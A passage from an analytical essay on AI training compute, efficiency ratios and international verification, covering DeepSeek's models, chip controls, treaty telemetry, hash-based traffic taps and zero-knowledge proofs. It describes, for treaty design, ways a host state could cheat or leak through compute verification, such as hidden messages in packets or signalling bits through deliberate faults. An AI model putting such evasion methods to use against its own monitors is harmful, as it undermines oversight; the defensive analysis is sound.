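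If so, V3 is evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rules but not much evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Amodei's point about scale is also well supported. A few tens of thousands of chips were enough for V3, but the controls were supposed to keep China from getting millions. The claim that scarcity caused the efficiency is harder to judge. Amodei denied it, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors. Slow connections between chips clearly shaped some of V3's engineering, but most of its saving over Llama came from its mixture-of-experts design, which companies with plenty of chips also use.

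People drew very different policy conclusions from the same evidence. TechTarget reported that at the April hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wanted Congress to embrace open-source AI and override state AI laws, while Allen wanted more money and staff for the agencies that enforce the controls.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek previewed its fourth generation in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, and the same rule of six operations gives their approximate pre-training compute:

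| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

In DeepSeek's own tests, the pre-trained V4-Flash beat the corresponding version of its predecessor, V3.2, on most benchmarks. V3.2-Exp, a closely related model, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so DeepSeek seems to have trained a better model with about a third less compute. It also used three times as much compute for V4-Pro as for V3, which fits Amodei's expectation that companies use efficiency gains to train stronger models. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was still 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models.

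Chip-hours would be harder to interpret for V4 than they were for V3. Huawei confirmed that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training, but DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Quartz (2026) reported that the split between the two was unknown. Huawei and Nvidia chips perform different numbers of operations per hour, so a total in chip-hours would mean little without the split.

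The gap between the final run and the full effort probably widened too. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* attributes months of delay to a training run that probably failed because DeepSeek was trying to make Chinese chips work. The table doesn't include that run's compute. DeepSeek also trained separate expert models for fields such as math and coding, then distilled them into the final model. A count of parameters and tokens doesn't include this additional training.

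DeepSeek updated its smaller line in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and a new architecture, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). The parameter total isn't enough to estimate the model's training compute without the number of active parameters. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported another version in October, which DeepSeek described as faster and stronger on benchmarks.

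By November, DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in its second funding round, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. DeepSeek had also blamed a shortage of high-end computing for the price of V4-Pro, which was up to 12 times that of V4-Flash. A company that could stay near the frontier on $6 million a year would have little use for $15 billion, so events since 2025 support the view that chips still mattered.

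### What telemetry would have settled

A treaty like the ones described earlier would have answered several of the questions that people were guessing about in January 2025.

A record of the chip-hours used in the V3 run would have directly confirmed or refuted the figure of 2.788 million. It would also have exposed the false token count in the earlier example, because training on 30 trillion tokens would have taken the cluster 110 days instead of 54.

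Server measurements by Newkirk and colleagues suggest that 2,048 H800s in training would draw about 1.5 to 2 megawatts, while a busy fleet of 50,000 Hopper chips would draw tens of megawatts. Even a crude power meter would be enough to distinguish the two if the treaty covered every site, since DeepSeek and High-Flyer spread their chips over several locations. A chip register would show whether any of the chips were H100s, but inspectors would need to examine the hardware closely. Allen described smugglers who had already sent servers to China and, when they heard that an inspection was coming, copied those servers' serial numbers onto other machines.

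Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chip-hours of research went into V3, and telemetry would have helped most with this figure. For example, 20,000 chips that were busy half the time would use 88 million chip-hours in a year, 31 times the total reported for training V3. The monitoring state would still have had to separate DeepSeek's experiments from High-Flyer's trading and from serving users. But telemetry would at least have replaced an estimate from unnamed sources with a measured upper limit.

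Even perfect meters would not have settled other parts of the dispute. A chip uses the same power to train on a page that ChatGPT wrote as on one that a person wrote, so no meter reading could test DeepSeek's account of its web data. If DeepSeek had deliberately bought answers from OpenAI, the evidence would be in OpenAI's customer records. Accidental distillation from public web pages would not appear in those records, and only an inspection of the training data could show its extent.

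An exact cost for the American model would also have been missing. Amodei gave a rough range for Sonnet's cost and declined to be more exact, and the ratio between the two models' costs depends on Sonnet's figure as much as on DeepSeek's. The US government could have asked Anthropic for the figure, but the public debate would still have lacked it.

Monitoring compute also cannot show what would have happened under a different policy. CyberScoop quotes Allen asking where China's industry might be if the United States had never restricted chips. An exact count of DeepSeek's chips would help answer that question, but analysts would still have to guess how many more the company would have bought and what it would have done with them.

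Outsiders also wouldn't have known how much each technique helped if DeepSeek hadn't published the results. Two of its eight test runs compared large models that were identical except that one used multi-token prediction. The technique raised the score on a coding test from 44.5% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the score on MMLU. Someone monitoring power use would have seen two jobs of nearly the same size.

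## What the estimate is worth to a rival and to the treaty

Even without a treaty, a state can learn a good deal about another state's computing from public documents, chip sales and satellite images. Treaty telemetry therefore harms the host only to the extent that it makes the rival's estimate more precise.

### Estimates without a treaty

Some developers publish enough for outsiders to calculate a model's training compute. For other models, analysts estimate it from indirect evidence. For example, comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI grades the figures in its model database by how far off they might be, at 90% confidence. "Confident" figures should be accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor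 of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 31.

When hints like these are missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A rival can't use this method to estimate efficiency, because it assumes that the model is about as efficient as the models it is compared with. If a host had reached its score with a third of the usual compute, the method would give a figure about three times too high and miss the host's efficiency advantage. To detect a secret advantage like this, a rival needs a compute figure from a source other than the model's performance.

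Chip sales are one such source, though they mostly show what a whole country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The total is equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling alone could account for 190,000 to 1.3 million. News of a plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips raised the estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Trade records give some further clues, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

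Chip purchases don't show how the chips will be used. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to use them to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train on them.

Satellite images show individual sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count the fans on a data center's cooling units, work out how much heat the units can remove, and convert that into electrical power and then into chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the growth of a Chinese site building by building, partly from signs in the images that the cooling fans were turning, and estimates that the site's capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026.

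But Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and it often can't tell which company is using a site. A site's capacity is also only an upper limit on the compute used to train a model there, so an analyst who knows it exactly still doesn't know how much went into one model. At its full 8-bit peak, the Horinger site could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, hundreds of times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

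### How much a meter adds

If an outside analyst estimates that the host trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, give or take a factor of 10, the run could have used anything from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A treaty meter accurate to within 25% narrows this range to between 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

The efficiency ratio improves less than the compute figure because the capability scores are still uncertain. The table takes the earlier worked example, with a ratio of 3.0, and combines each level of uncertainty about compute with the same uncertainty about the scores:

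| Source of the compute figure | Possible error in compute | Range of the efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Speculative" outside estimate | Factor of 31 | 0.09 to 100 |
| "Likely" outside estimate | Factor of 10 | 0.25 to 35 |
| "Confident" outside estimate | Factor of 3 | 0.7 to 12 |
| Treaty meter | Factor of 1.25 | 1.2 to 7.6 |

Only the last range excludes a ratio of 1, so the rival needs the meter to tell whether the host is ahead or behind. Metering therefore reveals a lot about a host that has always kept its compute secret, but almost nothing new about one that publishes its parameter and token counts.

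Public estimates may also understate what a rival government knows. ChinaTalk hopes that the United States secretly has a better count of China's chips. In a 2026 report, IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies collect information from Chinese laboratories' executives, research leads and computer systems, and develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation. If an agency already knew a run's compute to within a factor of 2, it could estimate the ratio to be between about 1 and 9, and the meter would add little to what it knew.

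The host doesn't know how good its rival's intelligence is, so it may assume the worst. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the host also has to consider what a rival may later infer from stored data with better tools. For example, a compute reading from this year could reveal more in two years if researchers find a better value for the scaling slope or write a better test for the old model.

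### Predicting a run in progress

Outside estimates usually come after a model's release, but a meter gives a figure while the model is still training. Suppose the host's last model scored 2.1 with 10^25 FLOP, and its new run has already used 5 × 10^25. If the recipe is the same and k is 0.168, the new model should score 2.1 + 0.168 × ln 5, or about 2.37.

This prediction doesn't need much precision. It doesn't use the monitoring state's own models, and a meter that always reads 20% low doesn't affect it, because only the ratio between the two runs matters. If that ratio is wrong by a factor of 2, the prediction shifts by 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. The host's unseen improvements are a bigger problem. If its recipes get six times as efficient each year, half a year of work adds another 0.15 units.

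An accurate prediction of a model's score may not show whether the model has the abilities that matter most. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a model sometimes gains an ability abruptly with only a little more compute, as happened with three-digit addition. A monitoring state could correctly predict a score of 2.37 and still not know whether the model can find serious flaws in the software used by the state's own banks.

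Under some treaties, this kind of prediction would be a benefit both parties had agreed to. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China could keep training large models but would have to declare big runs in advance, so that neither is surprised. A declaration gives useful warning only if the other side can estimate what the run will produce.

### Judging who leads

A state can test public models to find out which is best, without an efficiency estimate. The answer may still be unclear, because the leading models' scores often differ by less than their uncertainty. Outsiders also don't know who has the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind had 1.6 million, but the range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

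The efficiency ratio also helps show who would lead if both sides had the same compute. Without a treaty, equal compute is mostly hypothetical. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that this gives it a lead of about eight months. Ho and colleagues' results give a similar figure. If the two countries' recipes are equally efficient, a tenfold difference in compute equals 0.39 units, or a little over eight months of progress. The comparison is rough because IFP counts all of a country's AI computing, while the scaling slope applies to a single training run.

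A cap on training compute would remove that advantage for any two developers able to reach the cap. The developer with the better training recipe would then lead, so the treaty would make efficiency a more valuable secret while its compute monitoring exposed it. If one developer were three times as efficient as the other, it would be ahead by 0.18 units, or about four months at the pace of recent years.

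To judge a lead of that size, the monitoring state needs to know the ratio to within a factor of about 3. The estimate in the example, which is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, is just good enough to show who is ahead, but it can't distinguish a lead of one month from a lead of seven.

### Setting chip controls

Governments choosing how tightly to restrict chip sales need much less precision, because the options differ so much in their effects. IFP argues that stricter controls could raise the American advantage in compute from tenfold to well over a hundredfold. CFR, another American think tank, calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

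A decision on that scale hardly depends on whether Chinese recipes are two or three times as efficient as American ones, but a ratio of 10 would affect it by cancelling the whole American advantage. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 3 or 4 is probably enough to tell these cases apart. The treaty's chip register would be more useful here than the efficiency ratio, because the largest unknown is how many chips China has. ChinaTalk complains that without a credible count, judgments about whether the controls work can rest only on "hunches".

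Even an exact ratio wouldn't settle the policy argument, because people can use the same evidence of efficiency to argue for tighter controls or for abandoning them, as they did in the dispute over DeepSeek.

### Choosing targets for espionage

An intelligence agency could presumably use efficiency estimates to decide whose training methods are worth stealing, by weighing the compute those methods would save against the cost and risk of an operation.

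For this it needs to rank the host's companies, which it can do by comparing them with each other. If each comparison is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, a company five times as efficient as its neighbors would stand out, but one that is 50% more efficient wouldn't. The largest companies are already obvious targets. The estimate would matter most for a small company that nobody had been watching, if it turned out to have trained a surprisingly good model with modest compute. If the readings come from individual servers, they could also show which building the work happens in.

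The ranking could also mislead the agency, since a company might top it through distillation alone and have no secret method to steal.

### Deciding whether to stay

A state that is thinking of leaving an agreement, or fears that its rival will, wants to know how long the rival would need to train a forbidden model, which arms-control specialists call the breakout time. Breakout time depends on efficiency, because if a recipe needs a third of the compute, training takes a third of the time on the same hardware.

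Suppose the monitoring state's recipe would need 10^27 FLOP to make a model that both sides consider too dangerous. The host has one cluster the size of Horinger and runs it at 25% of its 8-bit peak, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. With the monitoring state's recipe, the run would take about 290 days. If the host is three times as efficient, the run would take 96 days. Across the full range of the ratio, from 1.2 to 7.6, the run would take between 241 and 38 days.

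The precision needed depends on how quickly the other parties can respond. If they need two weeks to detect the run and agree on sanctions, even 38 days is enough, and the state can stay in the treaty without knowing more. If they need three months, the range includes both safe and unsafe answers, and the state may have to plan for the worst one. This is the most demanding of the five uses, and the one where a mistake does the most harm.

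### Why the treaty needs the estimate too

The people running a compute cap need the same information that the host wants to protect. If better recipes cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If they cut it tenfold a year, it will take only 10^24. A cap of 10^25 FLOP meant to rule out the model would stop doing so after about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

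Daley describes this as a run that complies with the treaty but still produces what the threshold was meant to prevent. The parties can correct for it by lowering the cap, but only if they know how fast training recipes are improving. The most efficient recipe in any member state matters most, but its owner has the most to lose by revealing it.

Suppose the treaty's technical body follows published research, sees training efficiency improve threefold each year, and lowers the cap by the same factor. Meanwhile, one host is secretly improving tenfold a year. After two years, its recipe has improved by a factor of 100 and the cap has fallen by a factor of 9. The host can then legally train a model as good as one that would have taken 11 times the original cap when the treaty began. That model is 0.40 units above the capability the parties meant to allow, or almost nine months of progress at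 the recent pace.

A threshold can also move with the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by 2028. A rule covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would cover between 6 and 35. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it doesn't help with erosion, because the threshold rises as companies train larger models, and a cap meant to hold capability steady has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

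Lowering the cap would be contentious even with good data, because every reduction makes some planned runs illegal. Daley expects governments to argue over when gains in training efficiency have made the agreed threshold obsolete. Daley also doubts that training compute can be a permanent measure, because a model that reasons for longer can gain new abilities without another training run.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

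Cheaper training helps both the largest developers and everyone behind them. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model.

Suppose one developer can use 10^26 FLOP and another 10^25, and both become ten times as efficient. The smaller developer can now make a model that only the larger one could make before, but the larger one can now make a model that would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP, so its lead is unchanged. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large spenders will usually be first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, which will then spread.

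Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls the time before a capability spreads the critical period, during which governments can prepare defenses. An estimate of efficiency gives a rough length for this period. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in one year if it improves tenfold. Distillation or theft would shorten these times. IFP expected Chinese organizations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and wrote in August that this left about four months to strengthen American defenses.

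The large spenders' lead shrinks when better performance stops being useful, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. But a small lead can still be very profitable in fields where the winner takes most of the reward, such as automated trading. Military competition may be similar, in which case even a modest efficiency ratio would worry a rival.

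Pilz and colleagues also assume that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements. An efficiency ratio other than 1 means this assumption has failed for the two recipes being compared. The failure matters more under a treaty, because a cap stops the largest developers from using their extra compute on a single run. The access effect would then bring more and more developers up to the same level, except where a developer kept a better recipe secret.

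### Would accurate estimates calm a rivalry?

Accurate estimates are valuable partly because misjudging a rival's AI is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Two countries may therefore disagree about how AI has changed the balance of power, and could go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. The paper also raises the concern that a country might act hastily in a crisis for fear of being overtaken.

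Rendall and colleagues don't discuss efficiency ratios, but their argument suggests that an accurate estimate could reassure a government. One that believed its rival was 30 times as efficient might calm down on learning that the true figure was 3. The estimate would reassure only if the fear was exaggerated. They also note that scholars since Thucydides have seen real shifts in power as a cause of war, and if the shift was real, an accurate estimate would confirm it.

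*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the opposite view. It summarizes earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely, because it tempts competitors to neglect safety. In the paper's own model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are confident about what it takes to build such a system and don't fear catastrophe enough, both race, because the leader is sure of winning and the other side is desperate. With moderate uncertainty, pausing is rational in more situations.

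That result doesn't transfer directly to telemetry, because the uncertainty in the model is about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, while a compute meter reduces uncertainty about how far apart the two sides are. But the model also implies that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level, because a small sacrifice of safety could then decide the winner. An estimate could therefore increase that temptation if it showed a state that had thought itself hopelessly behind that it was only slightly behind.

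Daley thinks the effect of disclosure depends on how decisive the states expect the race to be. If they expect any lead to be temporary, both sides gain from warning each other about large runs. If they think the first to build a very powerful system could dominate permanently, the leading state has little reason to accept monitoring, while the trailing state might welcome it. An efficiency estimate could change whether a state thinks it is ahead or behind. A government that learned it was well ahead might decide that the treaty was protecting its rival, and one that learned it was behind might leave before the gap grew.

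Daley's argument seems the most useful for a treaty, since it explains why the same estimate could reassure one pair of states and alarm another. Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that politicians exploit real technical uncertainty to get the result they want. With a range as wide as 1.2 to 7.6 for the ratio, opponents of the treaty could tell their parliament that the rival was nearly eight times as efficient, and supporters could reply that the two sides were almost equal.

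Distillation makes a misreading even more dangerous, because a government that mistook its effect on the ratio for a breakthrough could abandon the treaty and start racing to close a gap that didn't exist.

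## How a treaty could limit what the two facts reveal together

A treaty can weaken or block the efficiency estimate by withholding the compute figure, the capability score, or the information linking the run to the model.

The table applies several options to the earlier worked example, in which the host's model scored 2.1 after training on 10^25 FLOP. The monitoring state's recipe would have needed 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that score, so the ratio is 3.0. The limit, the site total and the other runs are invented, and the ranges ignore the uncertainty in the scores.

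| What the host discloses | What the monitoring state knows about the run | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The run's exact total | 10^25 FLOP | 3.0 |
| A tenfold range | Between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 to 10 |
| Only that the run was below a limit of 10^26 FLOP | Less than 10^26 FLOP | More than 0.3 |
| The total for the whole site | At most 6 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 0.5 |
| Totals for five runs, without saying which one produced the model | Between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.6 to 15 |
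| The run's exact total, but no model to test | 10^25 FLOP | None |

### Reporting only that a run was below the limit

If the host reports only that its run stayed below a limit X, the monitoring state can put X into the formula in place of the actual compute. F* is still the compute its own recipe would need to match the host's model:

efficiency ratio > F* ÷ X

With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the ratio in the example is more than 0.3, which doesn't even show who is ahead. But the bound rises quickly with the strength of the host's model:

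| Host model's capability score | F* | Minimum ratio, limit of 10^26 | Minimum ratio, limit of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 2.1 | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 2.3 | 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 | 33 |

Threshold-only reporting therefore protects a host well when its models are ordinary but poorly when it has made a breakthrough. Uncertainty in the two scores helps the host a little. If that uncertainty is a factor of 2.4, as in the earlier example, a minimum lead of 33 times falls to about 14 times, which is still remarkable.

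A strict limit also makes the bound more informative. Companies that want the best possible model will train right up to the limit, so a rival who knows only that a leading model's training compute was below 10^25 can guess that it was close to 10^25. Hiding the exact number therefore gains the host very little.

Testing a run against several thresholds can reveal much more than testing it against one. Suppose the monitoring state knows only that a run used between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and the treaty lets it ask whether the total was below a threshold it chooses. Each answer can halve the range on a logarithmic scale. After four answers, the top of the range is only 1.33 times the bottom, which is more precise than a meter accurate to within 25%. A treaty should therefore fix its thresholds in advance and keep them few.

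Reporting a tenfold range is a reasonable compromise for some models. Such a range is about as precise as the outside estimates that Epoch AI grades as "confident", so a host whose compute outsiders can already estimate that well would reveal almost nothing new.

### Breaking the link, delaying the figure or withholding the model

Reporting only a site's total compute hides how much each run used, provided the site does plenty of other work. If one run used nearly all of the site's compute, the site total is almost the same as the run total.

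This option also suits only some treaties. A large site can perform far more operations in a few months than a per-run limit allows, so its total can't show whether any single run broke the limit. The total could, however, show compliance with a limit on all the computing at the site.

The host could instead report every run separately without saying which model came from which run. But if it trains five models and releases them all, the monitoring state can guess that the strongest came from the largest run and match the rest in order. The guess will sometimes be wrong, particularly if the host distilled one of the models, but it would narrow the range of 0.6 to 15 considerably.

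Delaying the exact total might work better. The host could confirm at once that a run was below the limit and report the total six months later. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a ratio of 3.0 is a lead of about six months, so the monitoring state's companies would already have closed it. The treaty body would still get the figures it needs to keep its limit up to date. However, the host would reveal how quickly it had been improving, and a rival could use that trend to guess its current efficiency.

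If a company keeps its model private, rivals have no performance score to compare with its compute, but the company can't sell what it spent so much to train. It could instead release a weaker version and keep the original for its own use, which would make its training recipe look less efficient than it is. Few companies would accept either restriction just to hide their training efficiency, unless the model was too dangerous to sell anyway.

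### Fingerprints in place of records

A host's word that it stayed below the limit gives the monitoring state little assurance, so that state needs a way to check the claim without receiving the underlying records. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because radiation measurements from a warhead can reveal its design. A system called CIVET analyzed these measurements and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed.

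Cankaya proposes something comparable for data centers in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The proposal relies on hashes, which are short strings that a program calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash or work back from a hash to the data. A host that has handed over a hash therefore can't later swap the record it was calculated from.

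The procedure runs as follows:

1. Inspectors put taps on the fiber-optic lines that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. The taps copy all the traffic.
2. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic in small batches, without interpreting it.
3. Only the hashes go to the monitoring state. A piece of glass splits the light so that the host receives an identical copy, recalculates the hashes from its own records, and confirms that the taps sent nothing else.
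4. The host keeps the original data, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic was.
5. Weeks or months later, the monitoring state picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the data behind them.
6. The host feeds the data into sealed computers inside its own facility. There are at least three sets: one that the host trusts, one that the monitoring state trusts, and one that a third party trusts. Each checks that the data match the hashes and repeats the computation.
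7. If the computers agree, they release a short result in a format fixed beforehand, such as confirmation that the records passed.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe the taps in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device also overwrites parts of each data packet that a cheating host could use to send hidden messages. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

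Random challenges reduce the number of records the monitoring state has to check. If a share p of the records is false and the state checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. The same 300 checks would be enough for a data center ten times as large with the same share of false records.

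Random checks give less assurance about a training total, because one false record could hide most of the computation. Suppose a host claims that a run of 500,000 steps started from random parameters, when it started from a model already trained with 10^25 FLOP. Three hundred random checks would have a 0.06% chance of including the first step, so inspectors would always have to check records like that one.

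Training is also harder to tap than question answering. According to Cankaya, the taps would have to surround a much larger group of servers, perhaps the whole cluster, or handle the very fast links between servers.

Fingerprints (hashes) make the contents of the host's records hard to steal, but a compute total is a single number, so a rival could find it by hashing every plausible total and looking for a match. To prevent this, the host has to add random characters to the total before hashing it. A power meter that reports to the rival would also reveal the total, even if the host protected its records well.

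Even the sealed computers could leak information. Cankaya points out that a malicious device could deliberately produce a fault, and that the presence or absence of a fault conveys one bit of information, a yes or no. In principle, four such signals could carry the four answers that narrow down a compute total in the earlier example. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults would trigger an investigation.

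A different approach puts the checks on the AI chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor attached to each chip that can verifiably report how the chip has been used, such as whether a job stayed below a limit. But a rival state might suspect a hidden weakness in any processor it didn't make. The paper suggests that each chip could carry two such processors, made by rival blocs, and lock down if the two disagree. Cankaya thinks researchers should give much lower priority to chips that two rival states could both trust, and prefers taps partly because inspectors could fit them to existing data centers.

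### What a zero-knowledge proof would reveal

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. If such proofs became practical, the monitoring state's own computers would no longer need to handle the host's data.

In general form, the host proves that it knows a secret w for which C(x, w) = y. For a compute limit, the parts could be:

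- **w**, the secret: the host's complete records of the training run.
- **x**, the public input: the hashes of those records and the limit X.
- **C**, a computation that both sides know: it checks the records against the hashes, adds up the operations and compares the total with X.
- **y**, the public result: "yes, below X".

The proof reveals only what x and y already imply about w, but that includes the fact that the run used less than X. Once the model is public, the monitoring state can calculate that the efficiency ratio is more than F* ÷ X, just as it could if a trusted inspector had told it the same thing. In the earlier example with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a model that scores 2.5, a perfect proof would still reveal that the host was at least 33 times as efficient.

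Cryptography can keep a proof from revealing more than the agreed statement, but the negotiators must decide how much the statement itself reveals. A proof that a run used between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would be as secure as a proof of a wider range, but the rival would learn almost as much from it as from a meter.

Today's proofs may also disclose more than the total. Cankaya notes that standard systems hide a model's parameters but make its architecture public, including the number of layers, because the architecture determines the form of C. A host that used such a proof to protect its efficiency ratio could therefore reveal part of its recipe. For a type of neural network often used on images, Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang have developed a method that also hides the architecture. It still reveals the model's approximate scale, which would help a rival estimate its training compute.

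The proofs also take a lot of computation. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The processing itself takes about 5 × 10^13 operations, which is a little under half a second on that chip at 40% utilization. The proof therefore took nearly 2,000 times as long. At that rate, proving every step of a 10^25 FLOP training run would take as much chip time as nearly 2,000 such runs.

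Random sampling works here too, so nobody would need to prove every step. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 chips that sets aside 100 of them to produce proofs about the answers its models give to users. With a 13-billion-parameter model, those 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the monitoring state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if the computation needed per proof keeps growing with model size as it has so far.

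Those figures are for answering requests, and a proof about a training total would have to work differently. Adding up a list of declared operations and comparing the sum with X takes little computation. Most of the effort would go into showing that the list is true and complete, and for that the host would still need taps or some other physical check that no unrecorded computing went into the model.

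### Sharing training methods instead

The opposite policy is to stop keeping efficiency secret. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it.

A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, compares four levels of openness:

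- **Total research transparency.** The public can see nearly all AI research, including code and algorithms. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders.
- **Filtered transparency.** Researchers and auditors work inside a secure area, and both governments approve the reports that leave it. The guess is 47%, mainly because researchers go home with the methods in their heads.
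- **Algorithmic security.** Researchers and auditors stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside. The guess is 14%.
- **A ban on large-scale AI research.** There would be no new algorithms to leak.

The authors call these guesses very rough and say they aren't security experts. But if the guesses are anywhere near right, a host would lose far more through its own researchers than through a compute total.

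One proposal is total research transparency. Research data centers would keep model parameters, some datasets and some training settings in a database that no person can read directly. Code and other records would go into a second database, and anyone could request information from it. Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte a second so that nobody could smuggle out the parameters, and all of it would be published. Members of the public could also buy computing time in these data centers and experiment on unfinished models.

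An efficiency estimate would be nearly useless as intelligence under these rules, because a rival could read the recipe and test it. The rival's companies could also copy whatever was published, which would push the ratio toward 1. The ratio might not reach 1, because the plan keeps a significant fraction of the training data secret, and Patel and Han found that better data saved more compute than better model recipes. Openness would also let a government see when a rival had distilled its model.

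The case for openness is mostly about safety. Outside experts could check companies' arguments that their systems are safe, and governments would depend less on the advice of the companies they regulate. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could immediately copy them.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by a METR staff member, adds a practical argument from METR's work on AI companies' risks. METR had to explain in advance how each question was relevant to a particular risk, and couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors.

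The most serious objection is that openness helps secret projects, which could use the published methods on hidden chips. The supplement acknowledges that this would happen but argues that bad regulation is a greater danger. It also argues that algorithms are extremely hard to keep secret anyway. Its main defense is therefore to slow the invention of new ones, which will work only as well as the two governments can enforce it.

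The leader would also lose more from openness than the follower. The METR staff member acknowledges that openness would require powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. The supplement says leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably object. Another drawback, according to the supplement, is that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad if they had to publish the results.

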